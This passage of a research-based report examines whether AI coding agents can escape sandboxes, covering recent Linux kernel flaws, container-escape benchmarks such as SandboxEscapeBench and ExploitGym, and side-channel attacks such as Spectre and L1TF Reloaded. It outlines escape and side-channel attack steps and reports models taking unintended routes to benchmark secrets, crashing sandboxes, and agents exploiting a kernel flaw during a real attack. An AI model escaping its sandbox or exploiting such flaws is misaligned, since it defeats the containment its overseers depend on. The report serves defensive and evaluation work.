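Default controls did better against Fragnesia, at least on Red Hat's OpenShift, a platform for running containers. Red Hat's author ran the exploit on a cluster with a vulnerable kernel, and it failed at once because the container could not create a user namespace. He then gave the container root, and finally almost every privilege OpenShift can grant, but SELinux still blocked a step the exploit needed. For Copy Fail, by contrast, the same author had warned in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) that default controls "probably aren't stopping it". He had become root inside a container almost immediately, though he failed to reach the host.

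He works in marketing for the company whose product he tested, and one person's failure to escape does not show that nobody can. The result is still consistent with the table above, because Fragnesia needs a right that the platform withholds, while Copy Fail does not need that right. Android's SELinux rules also appear to have helped. Privacy Guides' *Two More Major Linux Vulnerabilities Discovered* quotes the developers of GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android, who say that those rules block Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and another close relative.

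On Ubuntu desktops, the restriction on namespaces is an obstacle to the ESP half of Dirty Frag. A developer who lifts the restriction system-wide to sandbox Codex removes that obstacle for every program on the machine.

Administrators can also disable the modules that contain the faulty code. Against Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, this means turning off ESP and RxRPC, which breaks IPsec connections and AFS file shares but does not affect anyone who uses neither. Disabling a module only protects against flaws in that module, so turning off the one behind Copy Fail does not stop Dirty Frag. Docker also points out that this does not work if the distribution has built the code into the kernel instead of a loadable module.

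Filters help least when a flaw lies in code that ordinary programs need. GhostLock requires only regular threading calls, and a filter that blocked those would stop most modern software from working. The kernel's code for local sockets, which programs on one machine use to talk to each other, is nearly as hard to block. Even Chrome's filter for the processes that display web pages, though much stricter than a general container profile, leaves some of that code within reach. Google Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes how a member of Google's vulnerability research team went from running code in such a process to controlling the kernel. The flaw was in a feature, added in 2021, for sending a single urgent byte through a local socket. A filter can block this feature, but its author must know that it exists and that nothing important depends on it.

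### How researchers found the flaws

The discovery of Copy Fail began with Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori who had already studied AF_ALG. He suspected that few people had checked where the memory in cryptographic requests came from. Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, then searched the kernel's whole cryptographic subsystem, with instructions to examine every path from a system call. InfoQ stresses that this took a single prompt, but the prompt already included the most important insight, that programs could pass in cached pages of read-only files. In about an hour, the tool found the one routine, among many, that wrote where it should not, and it ranked Copy Fail as its most serious finding.

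According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, XBOW, a company that builds automated hacking tools, claims that its AI system did most of the work on CVE-2026-72018, from choosing what to examine to developing the exploit. The flaw is in software that imitates a piece of IBM mainframe hardware. The real hardware checks that a write stays within its memory region, but the software version copied data without checking, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026). Few people had examined this code because it did not run on ordinary computers until a recent reorganisation of the kernel. Human reviewers had thought a 16-byte write too weak to matter, but XBOW used it to gain root access.

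The flaw is less dangerous to a typical agent sandbox than this suggests, because an attacker needs system-wide rights to administer the network. Some privileged containers have those rights, but a normal sandboxed command does not. Red Hat's *Bug 2516386 (CVE-2026-72018)* (2026) rates the flaw only "medium".

In 2026, AI also helped a newcomer and a security company find Linux kernel flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that an intern at the Singapore firm STAR Labs, who was new to the Linux kernel, used AI to help find a flaw that gives an attacker root access. The security company Qualys asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for a timing flaw like Dirty COW. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the model found one in the XFS file system that had gone unnoticed for nine years, and wrote a working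 exploit that Qualys verified.

Most of these accounts come from companies that build or sell the tools, and none includes the number of scans that found nothing. The flaws are real, since kernel developers have fixed them. Some evidence also comes from kernel maintainers, who have nothing to sell. They told Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who had found five kernel flaws with Claude Code, that AI-written bug reports used to be mostly noise. InfoQ reports that the maintainers' security lists now receive five to ten valid ones a day.

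### From a fix to a patched machine

Kernel developers often fix a serious flaw within days. Theori reported Copy Fail on 23 March 2026, and the fix entered the main kernel source on 1 April. Anthropic reported a flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server on 16 February, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV* (2026) records a fix a week later.

After a repair enters the main kernel source, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributions each have to adapt it to their own version of the kernel, test it and ship it. The developer then has to install it and restart the laptop, because the old kernel keeps running until then. For Copy Fail, the repair had been public for four weeks when Theori disclosed the flaw on 29 April. Four weeks after that, on 27 May, Docker was still warning that Ubuntu had no patched kernel.

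Dirty Frag became public before a fix existed. Researchers and distributors usually agree on an embargo, keeping a vulnerability secret while they prepare patches, but this one was broken early. Members of the distributors' mailing list then asked Kim to publish at once. AlmaLinux shipped patched kernels the next day. When Fragnesia appeared on 13 May, no stable kernel contained the fix.

Some Linux distributions still lacked kernel fixes in autumn. Kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-80521, a flaw in local sockets that lets a process in a standard container escape to the host, on 6 August. The security firm Depthfirst published a working exploit 47 days later. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) found that Ubuntu still listed its 24.04 and 26.04 releases as vulnerable the next day. In October, *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With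 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux lacked fixes for a networking flaw. Anthropic says it used that flaw to run commands as root on certain servers.

A public fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so any delay before a distribution ships it gives them time to write an exploit. Depthfirst, which sells AI security products, claims that current AI models can write such an exploit in a single attempt. The claim would need independent tests before anyone relied on it, but if exploits do become easier to write, a distribution that ships fixes slowly puts its users at greater risk than before.

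### Why the count misleads

Cybernews reported around 1 October that Depthfirst had counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026. That is about 22 a day. Taken at face value, the count would mean that no sandbox on a shared kernel could offer much protection.

The number mostly reflects how the kernel project assigns CVE entries. The project has assigned its own since 2024, and its policy is to give one to any bug fix that might affect security. The project reasons that almost any kernel bug could be exploitable on some system, and that developers often can't tell when they fix it. This policy makes the list thorough, but an entry is not evidence that anybody can exploit the bug.

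For *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Alsawaf (2026), a kernel engineer at the distributor CIQ, had Anthropic's Claude models sort all 481 Linux kernel CVEs published between 1 and 23 July. Cheaper models discarded the clearly minor ones, and a stronger model examined the rest and tried to refute its own findings. Nine remained, each serious only for particular setups, such as servers that run untrusted virtual machines on certain AMD processors. The other 472 included wrong readings from performance counters, false warnings, and bugs in drivers for hardware that few people own.

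Severity scores do not distinguish the listed vulnerabilities much better. Copy Fail, GhostLock and XBOW's flaw all score 7.8 out of 10, even though an attacker can use Copy Fail from an ordinary account but needs network-administration rights to use XBOW's flaw.

Alsawaf's count of nine is also unreliable. The models judged most entries from a description or a code change without trying to exploit anything, and earlier passes made mistakes that later ones caught. The models also set some entries aside partly because developers had "already fixed" them upstream, but a system remains vulnerable until its distribution ships the fix. One of the entries set aside was CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the kernel's networking code that OpenAI's agents exploited during the attack on Hugging Face that same month.

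## Controlled tests of AI models against containers

A kernel flaw endangers a sandbox only if an attacker inside can find and exploit it. Researchers can test whether an AI model can do this by putting it in a container with a known weakness and telling it to get out. The most direct such test is SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

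### A container inside a virtual machine

Each test container runs inside a virtual machine, which acts as the host. The researchers put a file with a secret string in the virtual machine, outside the container, and a run succeeds only if the model submits that exact string. A model that breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities, so the researchers' computers are protected.

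The model runs commands in a shell in the container, usually as root, which normally has far fewer rights in a container than on the host. The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and has to read the file, but not which weakness they planted. It has no search tool, and each run has a limit on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Of the 18 tasks, four involve orchestration software such as Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the runtime (the software that starts a container) and the settings it uses. The other six involve the kernel. Some of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes and others are published vulnerabilities, but all have known exploits. The researchers checked that each task has a working solution.

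A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional would need.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time | Example of the planted weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | a container with full privileges |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | a container that can see and interfere with the host's processes |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe, the 2019 flaw in runc |
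| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | a Kubernetes flaw that exposes the host's private services |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | a flaw in the kernel's packet sockets |

The estimated times overlap because the levels also reflect how much specialist knowledge a task needs. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and their ratings were mostly within one level of the first expert's, though one gave Dirty Pipe a 5.

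### The first results

In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded in 40% of their runs at level 3, and no model solved any task at levels 4 or 5, which implies that GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in nearly every run at levels 1 and 2. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of its runs. Many runs cost only about a dollar.

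Later in the paper, Marchand and colleagues give 56% for Opus 4.5. The 49% figure is better because it comes from the main results and has a confidence interval (39% to 59%). Errors interrupted 13 of the model's 90 runs, and excluding those runs would give about 57%, which may explain the 56%.

In each task at levels 1 and 2, whoever set up the container gave it a right it should not have had. These tasks contain no software bug, so an up-to-date kernel would not have helped. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI's summary of the work, warns that such mistakes arise easily in developer tools and hastily built agent prototypes. Level 3 combines three kernel tasks with four that depend on the runtime or on excessive rights, so the score of 0.40 does not measure success at kernel exploits alone.

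The scores also depend on whether a model refuses or stops early. GPT-5.2 scored 0.27, well below the older GPT-5. It stopped before using its budget in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contained wording that looked like a refusal. Marchand and colleagues suspect a change in training but cannot confirm it. An attacker with a more persuasive prompt might get a higher score from the same model.

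If a model can reach the file by another route, a success does not prove that it exploited the planted weakness. During development, models found four such unintended routes. Two relied on default login details in the virtual machine and had nothing to do with container isolation. The other two used a known kernel flaw other than the one the task was meant to test. The researchers closed these routes and read the transcripts of successful runs to look for more.

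### Claude Mythos Preview and the crashed sandboxes

The results were soon out of date. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with 100 million tokens per run. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had crashed and the model could no longer run commands.

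The models caused these crashes, usually early in a run, by trying exploits that damaged the system they ran on. Of the 75 crashes the researchers found among the newer models' failures, 18 took down the whole virtual machine. The rest affected only the container or the software around it. Crashes accounted for 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failures and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because the model did not get the string, and because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. This scoring is sensible, but a crash is very different from a refused request, so Mythos Preview's failure rate of about 16% doesn't mean that containers withstood 16% of its attacks.

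The newer models also had 40 times as many tokens as the first group, so better models may account for only part of the improvement.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In SandboxEscapeBench, a model has to find a weakness before it can exploit it. To separate these two skills, Marchand and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 hints that named the planted flaw or its type. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models greatly, which suggests that finding the flaw was the main obstacle early on. With more tokens, hints still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, but GPT-5 did about as well without them. The researchers guess that exploring the container unaided taught GPT-5 things it later needed, and that a hint made it search too narrowly.

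*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can exploit 898 real software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorized code, and it proves that the exploit works by retrieving a secret string.

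In the kernel tasks, the model's program runs in a process sandbox called nsjail and needs the kernel's privileges to reach the string. Nsjail is closer to the sandbox around a coding agent than a Docker container is.

| Model | All 898 flaws | 193 kernel flaws | Kernel flaws with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
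| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers switched off the standard defences for the main results. In the kernel tasks, these defences are randomising the kernel's position in memory and limiting which programs may create user namespaces. The last column shows the results of rerunning only the tasks that a model had already solved, with the defences on.

GPT-5.5, the best model on kernel flaws, exploited only about 11% of them with the defences off. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every flaw, so some of the others may be impossible to exploit. Opus 4.6 solved one of the 193 kernel tasks in their tests, but failed only 31 of 90 runs in SandboxEscapeBench. Most of SandboxEscapeBench's tasks involve configuration mistakes or old flaws with well-known exploits, so a high score there does not show that a model can exploit an arbitrary kernel flaw.

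Unintended solutions are also a problem for ExploitGym's validity. Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 tasks, but only the 157 in which it used the intended flaw count as successes. An AI judge decides which flaw the model used. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, with its own Claude as the only judge. The researchers compared Claude's verdicts with those of human experts on 58 runs and found two mistakes. In both, Claude had accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw, so the total of 157 may be slightly too high. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the results, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

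A third benchmark, KEX-bench, asks models for only one building block of an exploit, such as finding where the kernel is in memory or overwriting a chosen location (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*). Claude Code running Opus 4.6 did best. Given a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, it solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. Models often crashed the kernel but could not control what the flaw did. When also given a proof of concept, a program that demonstrates the flaw, the same agent solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. This suggests that a machine still waiting for a kernel patch is at greater risk once somebody publishes a proof of concept.

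Scores on ExploitGym have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both without production safeguards. These scores are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 successes (about 17%), because OpenAI ran its models without a time limit. The announcement gives no separate score for the kernel, so it does not show how much better Astra is at escaping a sandbox.

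### Why failure on a small budget does not show safety

Across the SandboxEscapeBench tasks as a whole, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. If *s* is the share of successful runs and *T* the number of tokens, then approximately

*s* = *a* + *b* log *T*

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the difficulty of the tasks. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate. This can't continue once a model solves everything, and on the harder tasks the newer models levelled off earlier. Marchand and colleagues could not tell whether the models had reached their limits there, because crashes caused much of the levelling off.

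Individual tasks can differ considerably from the average. In one task, the container has a privilege that lets it read any file on the host, and the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens. Solving it seems to take a minimum number of tokens, so a model given fewer would probably fail however often it tried. In another task, the container can see the host's processes, and successful runs varied widely in length, so many short attempts might work as well as one long one. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a flaw is safe because no model exploited it with, say, 100,000 tokens.

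Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs only one success. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Five failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model with a one-in-five chance per attempt would fail all five about a third of the time. When Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through their 25 Linux tasks five times with a proof of concept, it solved about 41% of the tasks in an average run, but solved 21 of them at least once.

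How much time a test should allow also depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours for two models, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks long after two hours. A time limit also favours fast models. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out that ExploitGym's two hours gave some models about eight times as many turns as others. Their own test, *ExploitBench*, covers 41 flaws in V8 and instead allows every model 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

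A large budget doesn't help if the model stops early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) used ExploitBench to test the effect of making a model continue. The benchmark records partial progress by dividing exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro achieved 32.4% of the capabilities when it could stop at any time, and 53.3% when the researchers told it to keep going for up to 2,000 turns.

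They then restarted the model from a summary whenever it began stopping repeatedly, and told it to record any claim that a step was impossible as unproven. That raised the score to 67.0%. In about 14% of the cases where MiMo had declared a capability out of reach, it achieved that capability later in the same run. The gains shrank as the runs got longer, so more turns will not eventually solve every task.

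### What a planted flaw leaves out

The chance that a model escapes from a real sandbox is roughly the chance that the sandbox contains a usable flaw, multiplied by the chance that the model finds and exploits it. SandboxEscapeBench measures only the second, because every container in it has a planted weakness. Its results are of little use for predicting escapes from a correctly configured container on a fully patched host. They are more relevant to a machine that has gone weeks without a kernel fix, as many Ubuntu machines did after Copy Fail.

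All the planted flaws are public, and the vulnerabilities among them date from 2016 to 2024, so models may have seen exploits for them in training. AISI keeps a private set of tasks partly for this reason. OpenAI had the same concern about ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%. Astra scored 39.0% on 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the drop, but OpenAI says some of the new flaws may not allow a full exploit. An unpatched machine is at much the same risk whether a model remembers an exploit or works it out.

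Tests without planted flaws give a rough idea of whether models can find exploitable flaws themselves. FrontierCyber, from the AI security company Irregular, sets goals on real software and hardware, and some of the goals require finding a new vulnerability. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top category, "Elite". These challenges aren't specifically about sandboxes. OpenAI also reports that experts found Astra able to write privilege-escalation exploits for hardened operating systems, but gives no success rate. Outside a planned test, OpenAI's agents exploited a kernel flaw during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

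SandboxEscapeBench includes no monitoring or intrusion detection, so a model can scan the network and try one exploit after another without having to avoid detection. A company that monitors its containers might stop many of these attempts, but a developer who lets an agent work unattended on a laptop may not notice them. The prompt also tells the model to escape, so the scores measure ability and not how often an agent would try without being told.

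SandboxEscapeBench's 18 tasks cover only Docker containers and Kubernetes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox software, notes that no equivalent test yet exists for gVisor or for microVMs such as Firecracker. The benchmark also does not test bubblewrap or Landlock. The kernel flaws it uses could also affect a process sandbox, but some of its tasks give the container rights that such a sandbox would normally withhold.

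Marchand and colleagues also exclude hardware side channels, which need special equipment and timing conditions that are hard to reproduce in a standard test. A model would have little to measure in these tasks anyway, because the secret is a string in a file that no other program uses.

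## Side channels in the laboratory and on live clouds

Unlike the string in SandboxEscapeBench, a developer's real secrets are in use all day. The SSH key passes through memory whenever the developer connects to a server, and the browser attaches login tokens to most requests. Each use slightly changes the processor's internal state, and another program on the same processor can sometimes measure the change.

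Researchers have used side-channel attacks to read secrets on the production systems of Google Cloud and Cloudflare. VUSec, the systems security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, concedes that such attacks take expert knowledge and tend to leak data slowly and unreliably, and that many security specialists still doubt they are a serious threat.

### Timing a shared cache

A processor works much faster than main memory can supply data, so it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast stores on the chip. (The kernel's page cache is separate and is in main memory.) Each core, the part of a processor that runs a program, has its own small caches, and the cores usually share a larger one. The processor takes noticeably longer to fetch data that isn't cached.

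Programs that share a cache therefore affect the speed of each other's reads. Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner used this in *Flush+Reload* (2014), an attack that works when the attacker's program and the victim's use the same library. On Linux they usually share one copy of it through the page cache, even if one of them is in a bubblewrap sandbox. The attack repeats three steps:

1. The attacker's program removes a small piece of the library's code from the cache.
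2. It waits briefly, during which the victim may or may not run that code.
3. It reads the code and times the read. A fast read means that something, probably the victim, has just used the code and brought it back into the cache.

Suppose the library processes a private key one bit at a time and calls its multiplication routine only when the bit is 1. The attacker can recover the key by watching when that routine runs. The attacker's program only needs to read a library it is allowed to read and check a clock.

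Careful developers of cryptographic software prevent this with constant-time code, which performs the same steps and touches the same memory whatever the key is. In August 2026, AMD (2026) recommended such code against a newly reported side channel in all its Zen processors. This channel comes from contention for a core's scheduler, which decides when each instruction runs, so protecting the caches alone would not close it. Constant-time code protects only the programs that use it, and few people write a browser or a text editor that way.

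### A wrong guess that leaves a trace

Ordinary cache timing attacks reveal which memory a program used. Spectre also lets an attacker read what the memory contains, even if the victim's code is correct.

Suppose the kernel keeps a list of 100 entries and returns the one a program asks for, after checking that the requested number is below 100. An attack on this code would work as follows:

1. The attacker makes many valid requests. The processor's branch predictor, which records how earlier decisions in the code turned out, comes to predict that the check will pass.
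2. The attacker then requests a number far above 100, chosen so that the "entry" would lie where a secret is stored. If the processor has to wait for the length of the list to arrive from main memory, it guesses that the check will pass and carries on. It reads a byte of the secret.
3. The next instruction uses that byte to choose a position in a second table, and the processor loads that part of the table into the cache.
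4. The length arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards everything it did on the wrong guess. The kernel returns an error. The cache still holds the part of the table that the secret byte selected.
5. The attacker measures which part of the table is fast to read, and so learns the byte.

Researchers call a piece of code that can leak data this way a gadget. In Spectre v2, the second main version of the attack, the attacker trains the processor to guess the wrong destination for a jump, so it briefly runs a gadget elsewhere in the victim's code.

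A file rule cannot stop this, because the attacker never tries to open a file. The seccomp filter allows the system call because ordinary programs need it. The kernel's check on the list also works as intended, since the request fails. All the rules hold for the results the program officially receives, and so would a noninterference proof that doesn't model time.

### From the first papers to the 2019 argument

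Several groups published these attacks in January 2018. Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, tested processors from Intel and AMD and an Arm core in a Nexus phone. Paul Kocher and colleagues described the general method in *Spectre Attacks*. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues showed that an ordinary program could read kernel memory through the side effects of out-of-order execution, in which a processor runs instructions before their turn.

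Meltdown was easier to fix than Spectre. It depended on particular processors letting an early read reach forbidden memory, so manufacturers could change the processors, and operating systems could keep most kernel memory out of an ordinary program's memory map. Spectre depends on prediction, which makes processors fast, and on common code patterns, such as checking a number before using it. Fixes for Spectre have mostly dealt with one pattern or one part of the predictor at a time.

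Ross McIlroy and colleagues at Google argued in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that software alone could not remove the problem on existing processors. They studied programs such as browsers, which run other people's code inside their own process and rely on the programming language to keep that code away from other data. They concluded that such code could build a gadget for reading all the memory of the process, and that no known set of software changes would prevent every version of it. According to *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google gave up on stopping Spectre inside a process and changed its Chrome browser to put each website in its own process.

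The argument has held up for code that shares a process. Separate processes still share a kernel and a processor, so they aren't necessarily safe.

### Two recent attacks in the laboratory

VMScape, which Jean-Claude Graf and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, is an attack from inside a virtual machine on QEMU, a program on the host that imitates disks and other devices for the virtual machine. Processors are supposed to prevent code inside a virtual machine from influencing the host's predictions, but Graf's group found that this protection was incomplete when the host was running an ordinary program such as QEMU. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, the weakness affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. On a Zen 4 host, the attack read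 QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and exposed disk encryption keys.

Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, stresses that the attacker needs nothing on the host beforehand. Earlier demonstrations often assumed that malicious software was already there, which makes the attack nearly pointless. The fix, which Linux has adopted under the number CVE-2025-40300, protects the host by flushing the branch predictor before QEMU runs again. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%, consistent with the "minimal" overhead reported in the researchers' abstract. Root considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely.

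Interrupt Injection, from August 2026, is closer to the situation of a coding agent because the attacker is an unprivileged program on Linux and the target is the kernel. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan attack the defences that earlier Spectre research had produced. On AMD processors, developers had first rewritten the kernel's jumps so that the predictor could not misdirect them, but an attack called Retbleed defeated this. They then sent every function's return through one protected place, which another attack, Inception, defeated. The next defence, Safe RET, puts a harmless entry into the predictor immediately before each return, so that the processor's next guess leads nowhere useful to an attacker.

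Trujillo and Yan noticed that a gap must exist between cleaning the predictor and using it. On Zen 2 the gap is two instructions, or six bytes, long (The Hacker News, 2026). An interrupt, such as one from an expired timer, can still arrive in this gap, and Linux lets any user set timers to the nanosecond. While the kernel handles the interrupt, the attacker can contaminate the predictor again. The kernel then returns using a bad prediction that the defence was supposed to have removed.

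Each try is unlikely to hit a six-byte gap, so the attack tries very often, on all eight cores of the test machine. It found the kernel's randomised position in memory in all ten attempts, in a median of about nine minutes. It then read 4,096 bytes of test data at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. At that accuracy, an attacker would have to read a long key several times to get it right.

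In a separate experiment, Trujillo and Yan searched memory for the file that holds the hash, or scrambled form, of the root password. They found it in five of ten runs, and the runs averaged 18 minutes. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* overstates the result by describing the attack as reliably exposing the root password, since the file holds a hash and half the runs failed.

The complete attack worked on AMD Zen 2 with Linux's current defences switched on. On Intel, Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions in kernel code but did not go on to read a secret. MIT News reports that these mispredictions got past two protections, one in software for older Intel processors and one built into newer ones.

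AMD and Intel responded differently. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements the defence. AMD told the researchers that it planned a kernel patch, and one has reportedly been merged. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) states that Intel has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors and plans no new guidance. Trujillo and Yan object that the existing guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop the mispredictions on Intel processors. Nobody has shown a theft on Intel processors with this technique, but the missing step may only need more work.

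The fix for AMD processors is fairly simple. The kernel can clean the predictor again before it returns from an interrupt, or send the interrupted code back to repeat the cleaning. On older Intel processors, this could make the leak worse, because the leak depends on the predictor being in the same state after each interrupt, and cleaning makes a consistent state more likely. Newer Intel processors have an instruction that should help. Blocking interrupts altogether would work for a gap of six bytes, though it is unknown how much this would slow the system. It would not work for Intel's defences, where the gap can last for most of the kernel's work.

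### L1TF Reloaded on Google Cloud and AWS

Cloud providers often use one physical machine to run virtual machines for several customers who do not know or trust each other. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues rented machines from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) through ordinary accounts and tried to read one virtual machine's memory from another. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two flaws that the industry had known about since January 2018 and considered under control.

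The first flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), affects Intel processors up to Coffee Lake. When a program uses an address that its memory map marks as invalid, the processor should stop the access. Affected processors first look for the address in L1, the core's smallest cache, and briefly compute with any data they find there. A virtual machine controls its own memory map, so it can read any data in L1, no matter who the data belongs to.

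Turning off the feature that makes the flaw exploitable would slow virtual machines down too much. Providers instead try to keep other customers' data out of L1 whenever a virtual machine could read it. They empty L1 before certain switches from the host to a virtual machine. Many cores can also run two programs at once (hyper-threading), and both programs share the core's L1, so providers use core scheduling to prevent different customers from using the same core at the same time.

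These measures don't cover the host's own kernel, which can run on one half of a core while the customer's virtual machine runs on the other. Linux developers knew this but doubted that anyone could exploit such a short overlap. The second flaw, which makes the overlap useful to an attacker, involves "half-Spectre" gadgets. These are pieces of code that read a secret when the processor guesses wrong but have no following instruction that leaves a trace of its value. Developers considered them harmless and left many in place. Hertogh's group looked for such gadgets and found one in the Linux kernel's virtualization code that let a virtual machine make the host load memory of the attacker's choice into L1. The attacker's code on the other half of the core then read that memory through L1TF.

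On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attack runs recovered the complete private key of a web server in another virtual machine. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, but some took several days. When the researchers added virtual machines that kept the caches, disk and network busy, all ten further runs succeeded in about the same time.

On AWS, the same attack read some of the host's records and detected the other virtual machines, but could not read their data. AWS had removed customers' memory from the host kernel's memory map, so the kernel could not load it even when the processor guessed wrong. Saidi's *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* therefore says that customers' data on AWS's Nitro system is not at risk. The researchers' VUSec disclosure report agrees that there was no direct risk, but says AWS's security was still weakened, because an attacker who can read the host's memory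 can find the addresses needed to exploit another flaw.

Neither provider's monitoring detected the attack, although the researchers experimented for several months and had told both companies which machines they would use and when. Google had also been running a system since 2018 to watch for certain kinds of L1TF attack. Conventional monitoring looks for crashes, forbidden requests and strange network traffic, and this attack does not have to cause any of them.

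To protect other customers, the researchers ran only their own virtual machines on the test machines. Google and AWS confirmed that shared machines use the same hardware and software. A real attacker would also have to get a virtual machine onto the same physical machine as the victim, and the researchers did not measure how hard that is.

Linux has removed the gadget that the attack used. Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000 and introduced a system that keeps sensitive data out of the host kernel's memory map most of the time. Removing gadgets one by one is less dependable. In 2020, Google tried to remove all the half-Spectre gadgets it could find from this code, but the researchers still found one that worked.

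Newer processors do not have the L1TF flaw, but older ones stay in service for a long time. Public specifications suggest that at least four of the 20 Intel-based machine types on Google Cloud and four of ten general-purpose types on AWS may still run on affected processors. The number of customers using these machine types is not public.

### Cloudflare Workers

The Cloudflare attack ran without a virtual machine or an operating-system process of its own. Cloudflare Workers runs customers' small JavaScript programs on servers around the world. To start them quickly, Cloudflare puts tens of thousands of customers into one process and relies on Chrome's V8 engine to keep their data apart. The kernel treats them all as one program, so no kernel rule separates one customer from another. Google had abandoned this arrangement in Chrome because of Spectre.

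Cloudflare knew the risk and restricted the programs it runs. They cannot start extra threads or share memory, and their clock stands still while they compute, which should prevent them from timing a cache. After an attack leaked 120 bits per hour in a 2021 assessment, the company added a detector that watches the processor's performance counters for signs of Spectre, such as an unusual rate of wrong guesses. It moves suspicious programs into separate processes.

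Cloudflare staff and researchers from the University of Edinburgh tested these defences again in 2024 and early 2025, and published the results in August 2026. Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* explains how the attack got around the frozen clock. A program on Workers can open a network connection, so the attacking program got the time from another computer before and after each measurement.

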